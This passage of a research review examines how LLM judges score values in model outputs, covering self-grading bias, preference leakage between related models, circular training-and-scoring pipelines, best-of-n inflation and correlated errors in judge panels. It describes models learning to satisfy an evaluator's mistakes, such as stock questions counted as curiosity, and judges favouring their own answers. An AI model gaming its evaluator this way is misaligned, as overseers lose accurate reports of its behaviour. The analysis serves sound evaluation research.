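Detail can also be a misleading sign of how much a model prioritises a value. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) had models write arguments about moral dilemmas and used GPT-4o to rate how specific each argument was. Most of the models tended to write more specific arguments for values they gave less priority in their choices. One reason was that models sometimes added counterarguments when defending a value they ranked low. For example, a Qwen model that ranked respect and trust above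 avoiding conflict also argued for respect and trust in its case for avoiding conflict. A judge that rewards detail could therefore give a model high scores on the values that matter least in its decisions.

Warmth is hard to separate from several values because inducing a value often makes a model warmer. Arora and colleagues found that inducing any of their 15 values made models show more empathy towards users and validate them more. In one Mistral model, inducing open-mindedness produced the most empathetic and emotional language of all. If an evaluator mistook that warmth for open-mindedness, the score would rise even if the model had not become more willing to consider other views. These results are a reason to check the evaluator for this mistake, but they don't show that the extractor made it.

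Fluency could have a similar effect. For instance, a judge might rate polished advice from a large model higher for tradition than clumsy advice from a small one, even when both make the same recommendation for the same reasons.

### Marking down the value instead of the reasoning

A judge that scores reasoning may also respond to the values behind an argument. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspected this when their logic judge gave lower scores to advice based on achievement than to advice based on caring. But the arguments also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish whether the values caused the difference in scores.

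Matched arguments would test this more directly. One reply could say, "You want to be a leading researcher, and the ship offers the best training, so take the job." Another could say, "You want to look after your father, and the bakery lets you see him daily, so stay." Each gives a goal, a fact about how to meet it, and a recommendation that follows. If a judge consistently scores the second kind higher across many pairs, the values are probably affecting its scores.

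### Stated values and chosen actions

A model's statements about its values are another sign that may not match what it recommends. Rakshit and colleagues measured the gap with 4,941 requests for advice. They started from 1,194 scenarios in six existing datasets, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to emphasise different concerns without naming a value. For each scenario, a model did three things:

1. It stated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of the ten Schwartz values.
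2. It gave advice immediately.
3. It gave advice again after writing out four steps of reasoning.

ValueJudge labelled the advice, and the researchers used macro-F1 to compare its labels with the model's statements. The table shows the results for four models on the same 500 scenarios.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
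| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models gave advice that matched their stated values better than chance, but not closely. Reasoning made the match worse for three of them and slightly better for Gemini. Rakshit and colleagues call it "pseudo-deliberation" when a model invokes its stated values in its reasoning but gives advice that doesn't follow them.

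Rakshit and colleagues also checked which values in GPT-4o's reasoning reappeared in its advice. Security reappeared 68% of the time, self-direction 55% and benevolence 51%, but hedonism only 19%, and power and stimulation 17% each. They suggest that training for safe and socially acceptable answers leads models to drop self-oriented values from the final advice.

Some of this gap probably comes from the measurement. When ValueJudge finds no value, the comparison counts the advice as neutral. GPT-4o's stated positions encouraged benevolence in 82.3% of scenarios and were neutral in 17.4%, while on tradition they were neutral in 91.7%. A judge that never found any value would match the stated positions on tradition in 91.7% of scenarios, but those on benevolence in only 17.4%. A judge that often misses benevolence would contribute to the difference in the actual macro-F1 scores, which were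 0.561 for tradition and 0.249 for benevolence.

The models also stated their values under standard definitions, whereas ValueJudge used its own narrower ones. A model could therefore state that it would encourage benevolence, give considerate advice and still fail the comparison.

A recommendation can also serve a value without mentioning it. Suppose the assistant reasons that a year at sea would be exciting and then answers, "Take the job on the ship." ValueJudge would probably count stimulation as lost, because the answer gives no reason. Stimulation, power and hedonism reappeared least, and their definitions all exclude common cases, while the definition of security explicitly includes reducing uncertainty as well as danger. The same definitions applied to the reasoning, so they can't explain the whole pattern, but they matter more when advice doesn't state its reasons.

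The comparison between immediate and reasoned advice is more convincing than the size of the overall gap, because it uses the same statements and the same judge for both. Still, if the advice weighs the options more evenly after reasoning, the judge will label it neutral more often. That may be a real change in the advice, but it doesn't mean the model acted against its stated values.

### Short and long answers

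Nair and Wang found that value preferences inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from long ones. They tested five small models, each with and without assistant training. For the short answers, models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. The dataset lists the values behind each action, such as honesty and courage for disclosing and privacy for keeping quiet. To infer preferences from these choices, Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, a method for rating players in team games, treating the values behind each action as a team and the model's choice of that action as a win.

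For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values they preferred. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared. Assistant training modestly improved the match between short and long answers. Preferences from 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than with those from 5. The long formats generally agreed less when the arguments were about public issues such as crime and automation.

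These results don't isolate the effect of length, because the scoring method changed with it. TrueSkill adds up the strengths of the values on each side, so it usually predicts a win for the side with more values. In Nair and Wang's worked example, honesty starts with a score of 25. Choosing an action with five values over one with two raises the score to only 25.013, but then choosing an action with three values over one with four raises it to 29.465. The score therefore depends partly on how many values the dataset happens to list for each action.

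The method for long answers favours values that occur often. Suppose a model orders its arguments at random, and one value appears in 20% of them and another in 5%. Among five-argument answers that contain a given value, the common one first appears 51% of the way through on average and the rare one 58%. Among 20-argument answers, the figures are 24% and 44%. The common value seems strongly preferred even though the order is random.

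A developer can still conclude that a score from forced choices isn't a substitute for a score from long advice. To test whether length itself changes the values a model expresses, researchers would need to apply the same judge to short and long advice on the same questions.

### Tests that separate a value from its signs

The most direct tests change the value and its surface signs separately. The table shows how a developer could do this for tradition, assuming the evaluator also receives the user's question.

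| Test | Example | What a valid tradition score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Replace "tradition" with "what your grandfather began" | Stay the same |
| Name without the act | Praise tradition, then recommend the ship | Stay low, or become negative if the scale has a sign |
| Act without the name | "Take over from your father, as he did from his" | Be high |
| Padding | Add friendly sentences that don't affect the advice | Stay the same |
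| Opposite value | Induce self-direction in the model | Fall, unless it was already at the bottom of the scale |
| Unrelated value | Induce humour in the model | Stay about the same |

The first four tests use fixed texts, so they isolate the evaluator. Rewording the user's question instead would mix the evaluator's errors with changes in the model's answers, which can vary even without rewording. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted emojis five times for each text at a low temperature, and gave inconsistent answers for more than half of the texts. Their most frequent answers were also often wrong. An evaluator that gives the same score after every rewording may likewise be consistently wrong, so it has to pass the tests in which the score should change as well.

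Published evidence on these tests is uneven across the evaluators described so far. CLAVE has the most direct results, from tests on reworded and reversed texts. It passed only partly, since roughly one Schwartz label in five was still wrong. The figures combine both kinds of text, so they don't show whether rewordings or reversals caused more of the errors.

The revised advice offers indirect evidence that ValueJudge's score doesn't depend only on whether a text names the value. Its main comparison with human labels used randomly sampled outputs, which may include few texts that praise a value but recommend acting against it. The size of that comparison is also unclear, because the paper's main text reports 240 examples and the appendix reports 160.

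Poole and Jahanbakhsh's targeted prompt passed the test on unrelated values, but people gave the ratings, so the result is only weak evidence of whether their judge would pass.

Arora and colleagues tested the induced models without relying on the extractor, by giving them harmful requests and having another judge check whether they complied. Inducing empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more often, while inducing violence or deception made them refuse less. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from opposite values, and it suggests that the inductions changed more than vocabulary. But inducing creativity reduced refusals even more than inducing violence did, so refusals don't cleanly track a single value.

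Two of their other checks do not test whether the score is valid. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, which shows that the models kept those abilities but not that unrelated values stayed the same. Replacing DPO with another training method gave very similar value frequencies, with an average correlation of 0.95, but the same extractor labelled both sets of outputs, so the agreement does not show that its labels are correct.

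### When the surface is what matters

Readers see only the text, so a developer could reasonably measure just the signs of a value when the wording itself is the goal. A company that wants its assistant to greet customers warmly can count warm greetings, and a novelist who wants a character to talk constantly about tradition can count mentions of it. The same applies to some harms. An assistant's claim to have a body or childhood memories may itself mislead the user, so a judge that detects such claims is measuring the right thing.

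Even a developer who cares only about readers' impressions would need readers' ratings, because the evaluator has to respond to the signs that readers notice.

The argument fails when someone will act on the advice. The baker's daughter may enjoy a reply that honours her family's tradition, but if tradition is her priority, a recommendation to leave the bakery is bad advice. The argument also fails for comparisons between prompting and training, because prompting a model to express values explicitly will produce more value words even if both methods lead to the same advice. Surface signs of honesty can even do harm, because an opening such as "to be completely frank" makes a false reassurance easier to believe.

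## What goes wrong when a model grades its own value alignment?

An evaluator that relies on surface signs will make the same mistakes with any model's answers. Those mistakes are harder to find when the evaluator helped to produce the answers, or is similar to the model that did, because one error can then affect both the behaviour and the score. This dependence between what produced a behaviour and what scores it is called circularity. It takes at least five forms, and each can distort different results.

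| Source of the dependence | What it can distort | What it should leave intact |
|---|---|---|
| The same model answers and grades | How common a value seems; comparisons with other models | Differences between tasks, if the distortion is equal in all of them |
| Judge and model share a developer or training data | Rankings of models from different developers | Rankings of models equally related to the judge |
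| One evaluator selects the training examples and scores the result | The gain from training | The gain from prompting alone |
| Developers train or select a model for its score from the judge that later reports its success | The score of the final version | The score of the original version |
| Judge and model share a mistaken idea of the value | Whether the score measures that value at all | Whether the outputs changed in some way |

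One study can have several of these problems. Arora and colleagues used a Mistral model both to choose training examples and to score the outputs, and two of the eight models they trained also came from Mistral.

### Claude's values, as labelled by Claude

Huang and colleagues' study of real conversations comes close to pure self-grading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the values, and it was also the assistant in 91% of the sampled conversations. The extraction prompt didn't name the assistant, but the researchers acknowledge that the assistant is often recognisable as Claude.

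The researchers warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour because its training emphasises helpfulness. "Helpfulness" was the most common label, but a judge without this bias might have reported much the same, since helping people is an assistant's job. They tried to limit such biases through careful prompting and by having people check a sample of the labels.

"Values in the Wild" reports that the values extracted from Claude's replies fit well with "helpful, honest, harmless", the framework that guided Claude's training. This conclusion is especially vulnerable to self-grading bias because Anthropic trained the model that extracted them with the same framework, so that model may describe ordinary behaviour in the framework's terms. For example, if a reply tells a baker's daughter to read a research institute's contract before she leaves the family bakery, Claude might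 label this "harm prevention", while another model might write "thoroughness".

The differences between tasks are more reliable. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Overcounting both values equally in every task wouldn't produce this pattern. The extractor would have to associate certain values with certain subjects and label them there whether or not the assistant had expressed them.

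Even with self-grading, the extractor also reported unwelcome values in Claude's answers, such as "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations. These labels helped the researchers find possible jailbreaks, which they passed to Anthropic's safety teams. But the human check covered only the values the extractor had listed, so the number of such cases it missed is unknown.

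### Do judges favour their own text?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Much of the research on it builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). In that study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, 1,000 from each of two datasets. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of people, without being told who wrote them. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence in its choice.

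Comparing two models' confidence in their own summaries can show that at least one is overrating its work, even without knowing which summary is better. For example, if GPT-4 is 70% confident that its summary beats GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 is 60% confident of the reverse, the two figures add up to 130%, when they should add up to 100%. The sum was above 100% for every pair of models tested.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90% after fine-tuning on 500 articles. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it favoured them. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also favoured whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

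The correlation is suggestive, but the researchers say it doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The choices were also unstable. When the order of the summaries changed, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices and GPT-4 reversed 25%.

A judge may also favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations by using questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Models that answered more accurately favoured themselves more (correlations between 0.77 and 0.82) and were also better judges.

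For the strongest models, most of the self-preference was justified. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong. If it solved 95 of 100 such problems and chose its own answer on all 95 of those and on 4 of the other 5, then 95 of its 99 votes for itself would be correct.

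That 86% may still not be favouritism. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with an extra comparison. Whenever the judge's own answer was the inferior one, they replaced it with an inferior answer from another model and asked the judge again. Their measure is

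excess = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) - P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

where both inferior answers compete against the same better one. If the judge is merely confused by the question, the excess should be about zero. The table shows some of their results in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 |
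| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 30.6 | -5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual knowledge | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended requests | 39.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | -17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that a judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and that about half of the earlier results lose statistical significance. The average understates the bias that remains in some judges, because it counts a reversed bias as a reduction of more than 100%. Gemma 2 9B, for example, kept about half of its apparent bias on open-ended requests.

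The result for GPT-4 comes from one of the two datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. On both, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than another model's, which is the opposite of self-preference. However, the inferior summaries were identified by GPT-5, which has the same developer as both judges.

Newer models vary even more. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues collected answers to 100 everyday requests from 20 models. Two outside models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

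Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, but when it compared two other models' answers, it chose a given one both times in only 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, choosing its own both times in 19% of pairs and a given answer from another model both times in 42%.

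Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the second figure from the first removes general preferences, such as one for long answers, but this seems too strong. The second figure averages over many models, some of which write long answers and some short ones. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them would therefore still seem to favour itself. The inflated score is a problem for a developer either way, but the cause affects which other models' answers the judge would also overrate.

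### What carries over to value scores

In all of these studies, judges decided which answer was better or correct, whereas a value judge has to decide whether an answer expresses a value such as tradition. A judge could overrate its own advice and still correctly report that the advice opposes tradition. Self-preference is more likely to inflate scores for values that are also forms of praise, such as honesty and fairness. It could lower scores for deception by making the judge less likely to find it in its own answers. These are predictions, since the experiments didn't measure values.

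Comparing scores before and after an induction removes some of the distortion, but only if the judge favours both versions equally. Suppose a model really expresses honesty in 30% of its answers before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards. When the original model judges both sets, it adds 10 percentage points to the score for its own answers but none to the score for the new ones, because their style is so different. The reported frequencies are then 40% and 50%, so the measured gain is only half the real one. Self-preference can therefore hide the effect of a successful induction, and it can also make a failed one look more effective than it was.

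The most worrying result for values is that judges can be too lenient when their own answer is wrong. A model that misunderstands what honesty requires may write a dishonest answer and then, because of the same misunderstanding, grade it as honest. It would be just as lenient with another model's dishonest answer, so the control in Roytburg and colleagues would correctly exclude this error from a measure of favouritism. But the developer's honesty score would still be wrong. Self-grading is therefore least reliable when an attempt to instil a value has failed because the model misunderstood it.

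Values also lack an answer key. Chen and colleagues could run a program or check a number to tell whether an answer was right, but someone has to decide whether a reply expresses the value of tradition before anyone can say that a judge was wrong. Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to decide which answer was inferior on open-ended tasks, and they warn that these labels may also be biased.

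### Related models and preference leakage

Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee independence, because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. If GPT-4o writes a small model's training examples, it may later favour that model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

They gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each model's responses. They call the trained copies "students". The three large models then judged the students against each other. For each student, the researchers compared the win rate from its own teacher with the win rate from the other student's teacher:

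leakage = (W_teacher - W_average) / W_average

W_average is the mean of the two win rates. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the leakage is (60 - 50) / 50, or 20%. The final score is the average leakage for the two students in the pair.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama it was -0.1%, even though each was judging its own student, possibly because the two models favour similar answers. The measure depends on disagreement between two judges, so it would miss a bias they shared.

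The next table shows how the score changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. All of these tests used students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

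A second generation of training hardly reduced the effect. In the second row, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's text and another on the first model's text, and the judge still favoured the second model. Companies seldom publish full lists of their training data, so a developer may not know that an outside judge is related to the model in this way. A judge seems to favour a model much less when the two share only a brand name.

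The judges favoured their students' answers without reliably recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify these answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. A small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%.

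A difference between two judges doesn't show which is mistaken, but Li and colleagues also used human labels. They took pairs of responses in which one came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs and people had chosen the better response. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's response 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other.

Leakage was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger for subjective ones, such as writing. This gives some reason to expect it in value scores, which also depend on interpretation. But value studies so far show little sign that judges favour related models. The extractor in Arora and colleagues was a Mistral model, but with both training and prompting it found the target value more often in OLMo's assistant model (56.4%) than in Mistral's (48.8%). When larger Mistral and Llama models checked the extractor's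 labels, the Mistral model also confirmed fewer of them. These comparisons can't rule leakage out, because the models differ in how well they follow instructions.

### The extractor that chose the training pairs

In the study by Arora and colleagues, training could pass the extractor's mistakes on to the models that the extractor later scored. For example, raters confirmed curiosity in only 54% of the training examples for that value.

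Suppose the extractor treats any closing question as curiosity, and a user asks why bread dough rises faster in summer. One response explains that yeast works faster in the warmth, finds it odd that slow, cold dough often tastes better, and explores why. The other gives the same fact about yeast and ends, "Would you like to know more about baking?" The error then passes through the study as follows:

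1. The extractor finds curiosity only in the second response, so the pair enters the training set with the second response marked as preferred.
2. Training makes responses like the second more probable and responses like the first less probable. The model therefore learns to ask stock questions, and may also learn to explore less.
3. The trained model ends more of its answers with stock questions, and the extractor counts each one as curiosity.

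Suppose 5% of the model's answers showed real curiosity before training, and another 4% ended with a stock question. After training, the figures are 3% and 20%. The extractor counts both kinds as curiosity, so its total rises from 9% to 23% even though real curiosity has fallen.

The selection step gives the extractor a lot of influence. In 8,452 of the curiosity set's 15,758 pairs, the extractor found curiosity only in the response that the original dataset had marked as worse, so the researchers swapped the marks. The extractor's label therefore overrode the earlier judgement of a person or model in over half of the set. This is how the method should work when the label is right, but when the label is wrong, the pair trains the model to do the opposite of what was intended.

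Only a consistent error has this effect. If the extractor labelled 46% of the pairs at random, those labels would largely cancel out. Training would be weaker, but it wouldn't teach the model a habit that the extractor later rewards. A stock question looks much the same in every example, so it is probably easier to learn than real curiosity. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the smallest students showed the most leakage because small models may learn only features that recur often, such as format.

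There is no evidence that the extractor made exactly this mistake, but the raters might have missed it, because their guidelines also allowed follow-up questions to count as curiosity. The risk is somewhat lower because the test outputs were texts about political issues, where a stock question is less natural than in an ordinary answer. A habit of asking such questions, learned in chat, would have to carry over to those texts before it could raise the score.

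Arora and colleagues cite the values found in the trained models' outputs as further evidence that the training sets contained the right values. This argument is circular, because a consistent misreading of curiosity would produce the same result. The human ratings of the training examples are much better evidence, since they don't depend on a model's judgement, but they are weak for curiosity and even weaker for empathy.

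Varying the strength of training also doesn't show whether a model has become more curious or has only learned to ask stock questions. The researchers trained each model with four settings of β, which limits how far DPO training can change the model. The extractor found curiosity in 8% of outputs at the tightest setting and 25% at the loosest. Both real curiosity and a habit of asking stock questions should become more common as the limit is loosened.

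The circularity affects only some of the results. Arora and colleagues prompted some models without training them, so those models' large gains don't depend on which pairs the extractor selected. The circularity matters most for base models, because they barely responded to prompting alone and their gains came from training.

The steering study by Han and colleagues is similarly circular, because GPT-4o-mini both sorted the responses used to derive each steering direction and judged the steered results.

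The closest measured parallel comes from Li and colleagues. In one test, they had each large model choose the better of two responses to each prompt, trained students on those choices with DPO, and then had the large models judge the students. Leakage averaged 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the large models had written the training responses themselves. Choosing between responses therefore seems to pass on less of a judge's preferences than writing them does. But those judges chose on general quality. A specific and consistent mistake about one value might pass on more easily, which this experiment doesn't test.

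### Optimising against the judge

An extractor that labels a fixed set of pairs can reward only the mistakes in those pairs. The risk is greater when a developer keeps having the judge score a model's new outputs and rewards the high-scoring ones, because training can then lead the model to errors that no existing text would have revealed.

Even choosing the best of several drafts inflates the score. Suppose drafts vary in how strongly they express tradition, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's error also has a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, then on average:

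| Drafts to choose from | Judge's score for the winner, above average | Winner's real strength, above average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Half of the apparent gain is error, because a draft can win either by expressing tradition strongly or because the judge overrates it. Nobody selected the original model's drafts, so its score isn't inflated in this way, and the comparison is unfair even though the same judge scored both versions.

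This can happen without any training. A developer makes the same kind of selection by trying 16 prompts, or saving 16 versions of a model during training, and reporting the one with the highest tradition score. Arora and colleagues avoided this when choosing β. They used 0.1, a common default, for most of their results, although the loosest setting gave much higher scores for most values. Creativity, for example, appeared in 51% of outputs at the loosest setting and 22% at the default.

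In Rakshit and colleagues' study of revised advice, later revisions may have fitted the advice to the errors of ValueJudge, the judge that scored it. ValueJudge also helped approve the revisions, and in the second round its score rose while people's preference for the revised advice fell slightly. That drop could be chance, but we would also expect it if the revisions were fitting the judge's errors.

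If the judge's errors are small compared with the real differences between drafts, most of the gain from optimisation is real. With an error of 0.2 points instead of 1, only about 4% of the gain in the example would be error. But the judge may be less accurate on text that training has shaped to score well than on ordinary text.

### When everyone misreads the value

Even if the judge comes from another company, shares no known training data with the model, and had no part in training it, the score can still be wrong if both models learned the same mistaken idea of the value from similar public text. For example, if both treat hedging as honesty, the model will hedge when asked to be honest, and the judge will score that as a success.

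Different models can misread values in the same way. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the tendency to label universalism as benevolence recurred across the models they tested. If models also confuse the two when they write, a model told to express benevolence could produce a text about fairness to all people, and a judge model from another company could accept it as benevolence.

Adding more judges may not reveal a problem like this. Five judges that misread a value in the same way will agree, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. Repeated tests will also give consistent results. The score may still show that the model changed, and even rank versions by how much they changed, but it won't measure the value it is named after. Only a comparison with a source that doesn't share the misreading, such as labels from people who understand the value differently, can expose the mistake.

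### The case for self-grading

Developers still have good reasons to grade with their own models. Huang and colleagues used Claude partly so that nobody had to read users' private conversations, and sending those conversations to another company's model would have raised the same privacy concern. A developer may also be unwilling to send an unreleased model's outputs to a competitor.

Cost is another reason, although an outside model saves nearly as much over human raters as the developer's own model does. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers for quality, and estimated that three human ratings of each answer would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500.

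Self-grading can also be more accurate than grading by another model. Chen and colleagues found that models which answer better generally judge better, so a company's strongest model may be the best judge it has. Huang and colleagues add that Claude may be better than other models at recognising the principles behind its own answers. If an assistant declines to guess whether a baker's daughter would enjoy life at sea, an outside judge might label this "caution", while a judge with the same training might recognise it as the honesty about uncertainty that the developer intended.

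These reasons also apply to a system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model and its tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, calls it a conflict of interest when a model, or one closely related to it, evaluates safety-filtered versions of that model. This claim is an argument rather than a measured result, and the term fits the company better than the judge because the company benefits from a flattering score. Because LongCat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have opposite biases, readers also can't correct a self-graded honesty score by subtracting a standard amount. They would need to know which model graded the answers, how its instructions defined honesty, and whether the same judge had influenced the training.

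Information about what the developer intended helps a model assess whether its answer follows the developer's definition of a value, but makes it worse at predicting how users will see the answer. For example, a model that learned in training to associate refusing to guess with honesty may give full marks to a reply that a user finds evasive.

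## How can the grading be made independent?

### Judges from other developers

If the judge comes from another company, the model no longer grades its own answers. But the two models may still make the same mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that the strongest models have many mistakes in common.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Yet their errors correlated at 0.56 on average, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six most capable judges in the study, two from different companies shared errors about as much (0.42) as two of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Some of this overlap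 may come from mistakes in the trusted labels, since accurate judges would all seem wrong about a mislabelled pair.

These errors concerned which answer was better, not which value an answer expressed. But Chetvergov and colleagues found that models from different families confuse the same pairs of values, so value judges probably share errors too. An outside judge still protects well against self-preference, but its agreement with the developer's own judge is only weak evidence that either one identifies tradition correctly.

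### Panels of judges

A panel combines the votes of several judges, which works best if their errors are independent. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n - 1)ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label of 100 people was the reference. The errors correlated at 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

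The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the judges' votes were independent. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two other datasets the best single judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid-Skene model, closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and the simulated accuracy.

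Panels sometimes do better than single judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations within families than across them on one dataset but slightly lower correlations within families on another, so choosing different families doesn't guarantee independence.

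A more independent panel can also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to the six most capable judges, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On pairs from a safety dataset, which is closer to a judgement of values, those three judges averaged 71% individually, and their majority vote scored only 68%.

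Panels can also make a result look more certain than it is. If ten judges score 100 responses, the study has 1,000 votes but only 100 responses. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs and tested each sample for a difference between two systems. On one type of task, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

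A developer who uses a panel should therefore report each judge's score as well as the majority's. A split vote is a good reason for a person to read the response, but nobody should skip a response just because the judges agreed.

### One evaluator for training, another for testing

When the same evaluator selects the training examples and scores the trained model, the model can score well by learning the evaluator's mistakes. A developer can reduce this risk by using a different evaluator for scoring. Arora and colleagues, for example, could have used the larger Llama model that checked their training examples, instead of the Mistral extractor, to score the trained models' outputs.

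This only works if the second evaluator doesn't make the same mistakes. In the earlier curiosity example, real curiosity fell from 5% to 3% of answers while stock questions rose from 4% to 20%. An evaluator that mistook just a quarter of the stock questions for real curiosity would still report a rise, from 6% to 8%.

The second evaluator should have its own prompt too, because the prompt itself can cause errors. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" labels among the examples in the judge's prompt. With too many "yes" examples, the judge accepted more answers, which raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, but its agreement with people did not improve. An equal excess of "no" examples had no such effect. The experiment used only one judge and one answering model, but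 it suggests that two evaluators with the same unbalanced examples could both report a false gain.

The evidence for separating evaluators comes mainly from work on preference leakage, which found much less leakage when the judge was only distantly related to the model that wrote the training data. Li and colleagues define leakage by comparing a related judge with an unrelated one of similar ability, and a developer can make the same comparison for values. If the gain from training is much larger when measured with the evaluator that chose the training pairs than with an unrelated one, but the gain from prompting is similar with both, training has probably rewarded the first evaluator's mistakes.

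### Hiding who wrote the response

A judge can react to the name of the model that wrote a response, as Panickssery and colleagues found when they swapped the labels on summaries. Removing the name prevents this. A value judge also shouldn't receive any instruction the model was given to express the value, or any information about which version of the model wrote the response, because either could make the judge more likely to report the value.

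A response's style may still reveal its author. Having another model rewrite the responses to disguise their style roughly halved the leakage that Li and colleagues measured. Rewriting is risky for value scores, however, because the wording itself may express the value. Removing a reply's warmth, for example, may also remove its empathy.

Hiding the author also doesn't help when a judge accepts the same mistake from any model. Roytburg and colleagues reran an earlier reading-comprehension experiment on disguised authorship and added their comparison with other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B chose other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than its own, which it chose 33.5% of the time. Without the comparison, that 33.5% would have looked like favouritism. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. Of the three judges, only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

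### Human labels on the induced model's outputs

Human labels don't depend on a language model, so they can expose mistakes that every available judge shares. They need to cover the induced model's own outputs, because a judge may make different errors on training examples or on another model's text. Wei likewise warns that validation results apply best to conditions like those tested.

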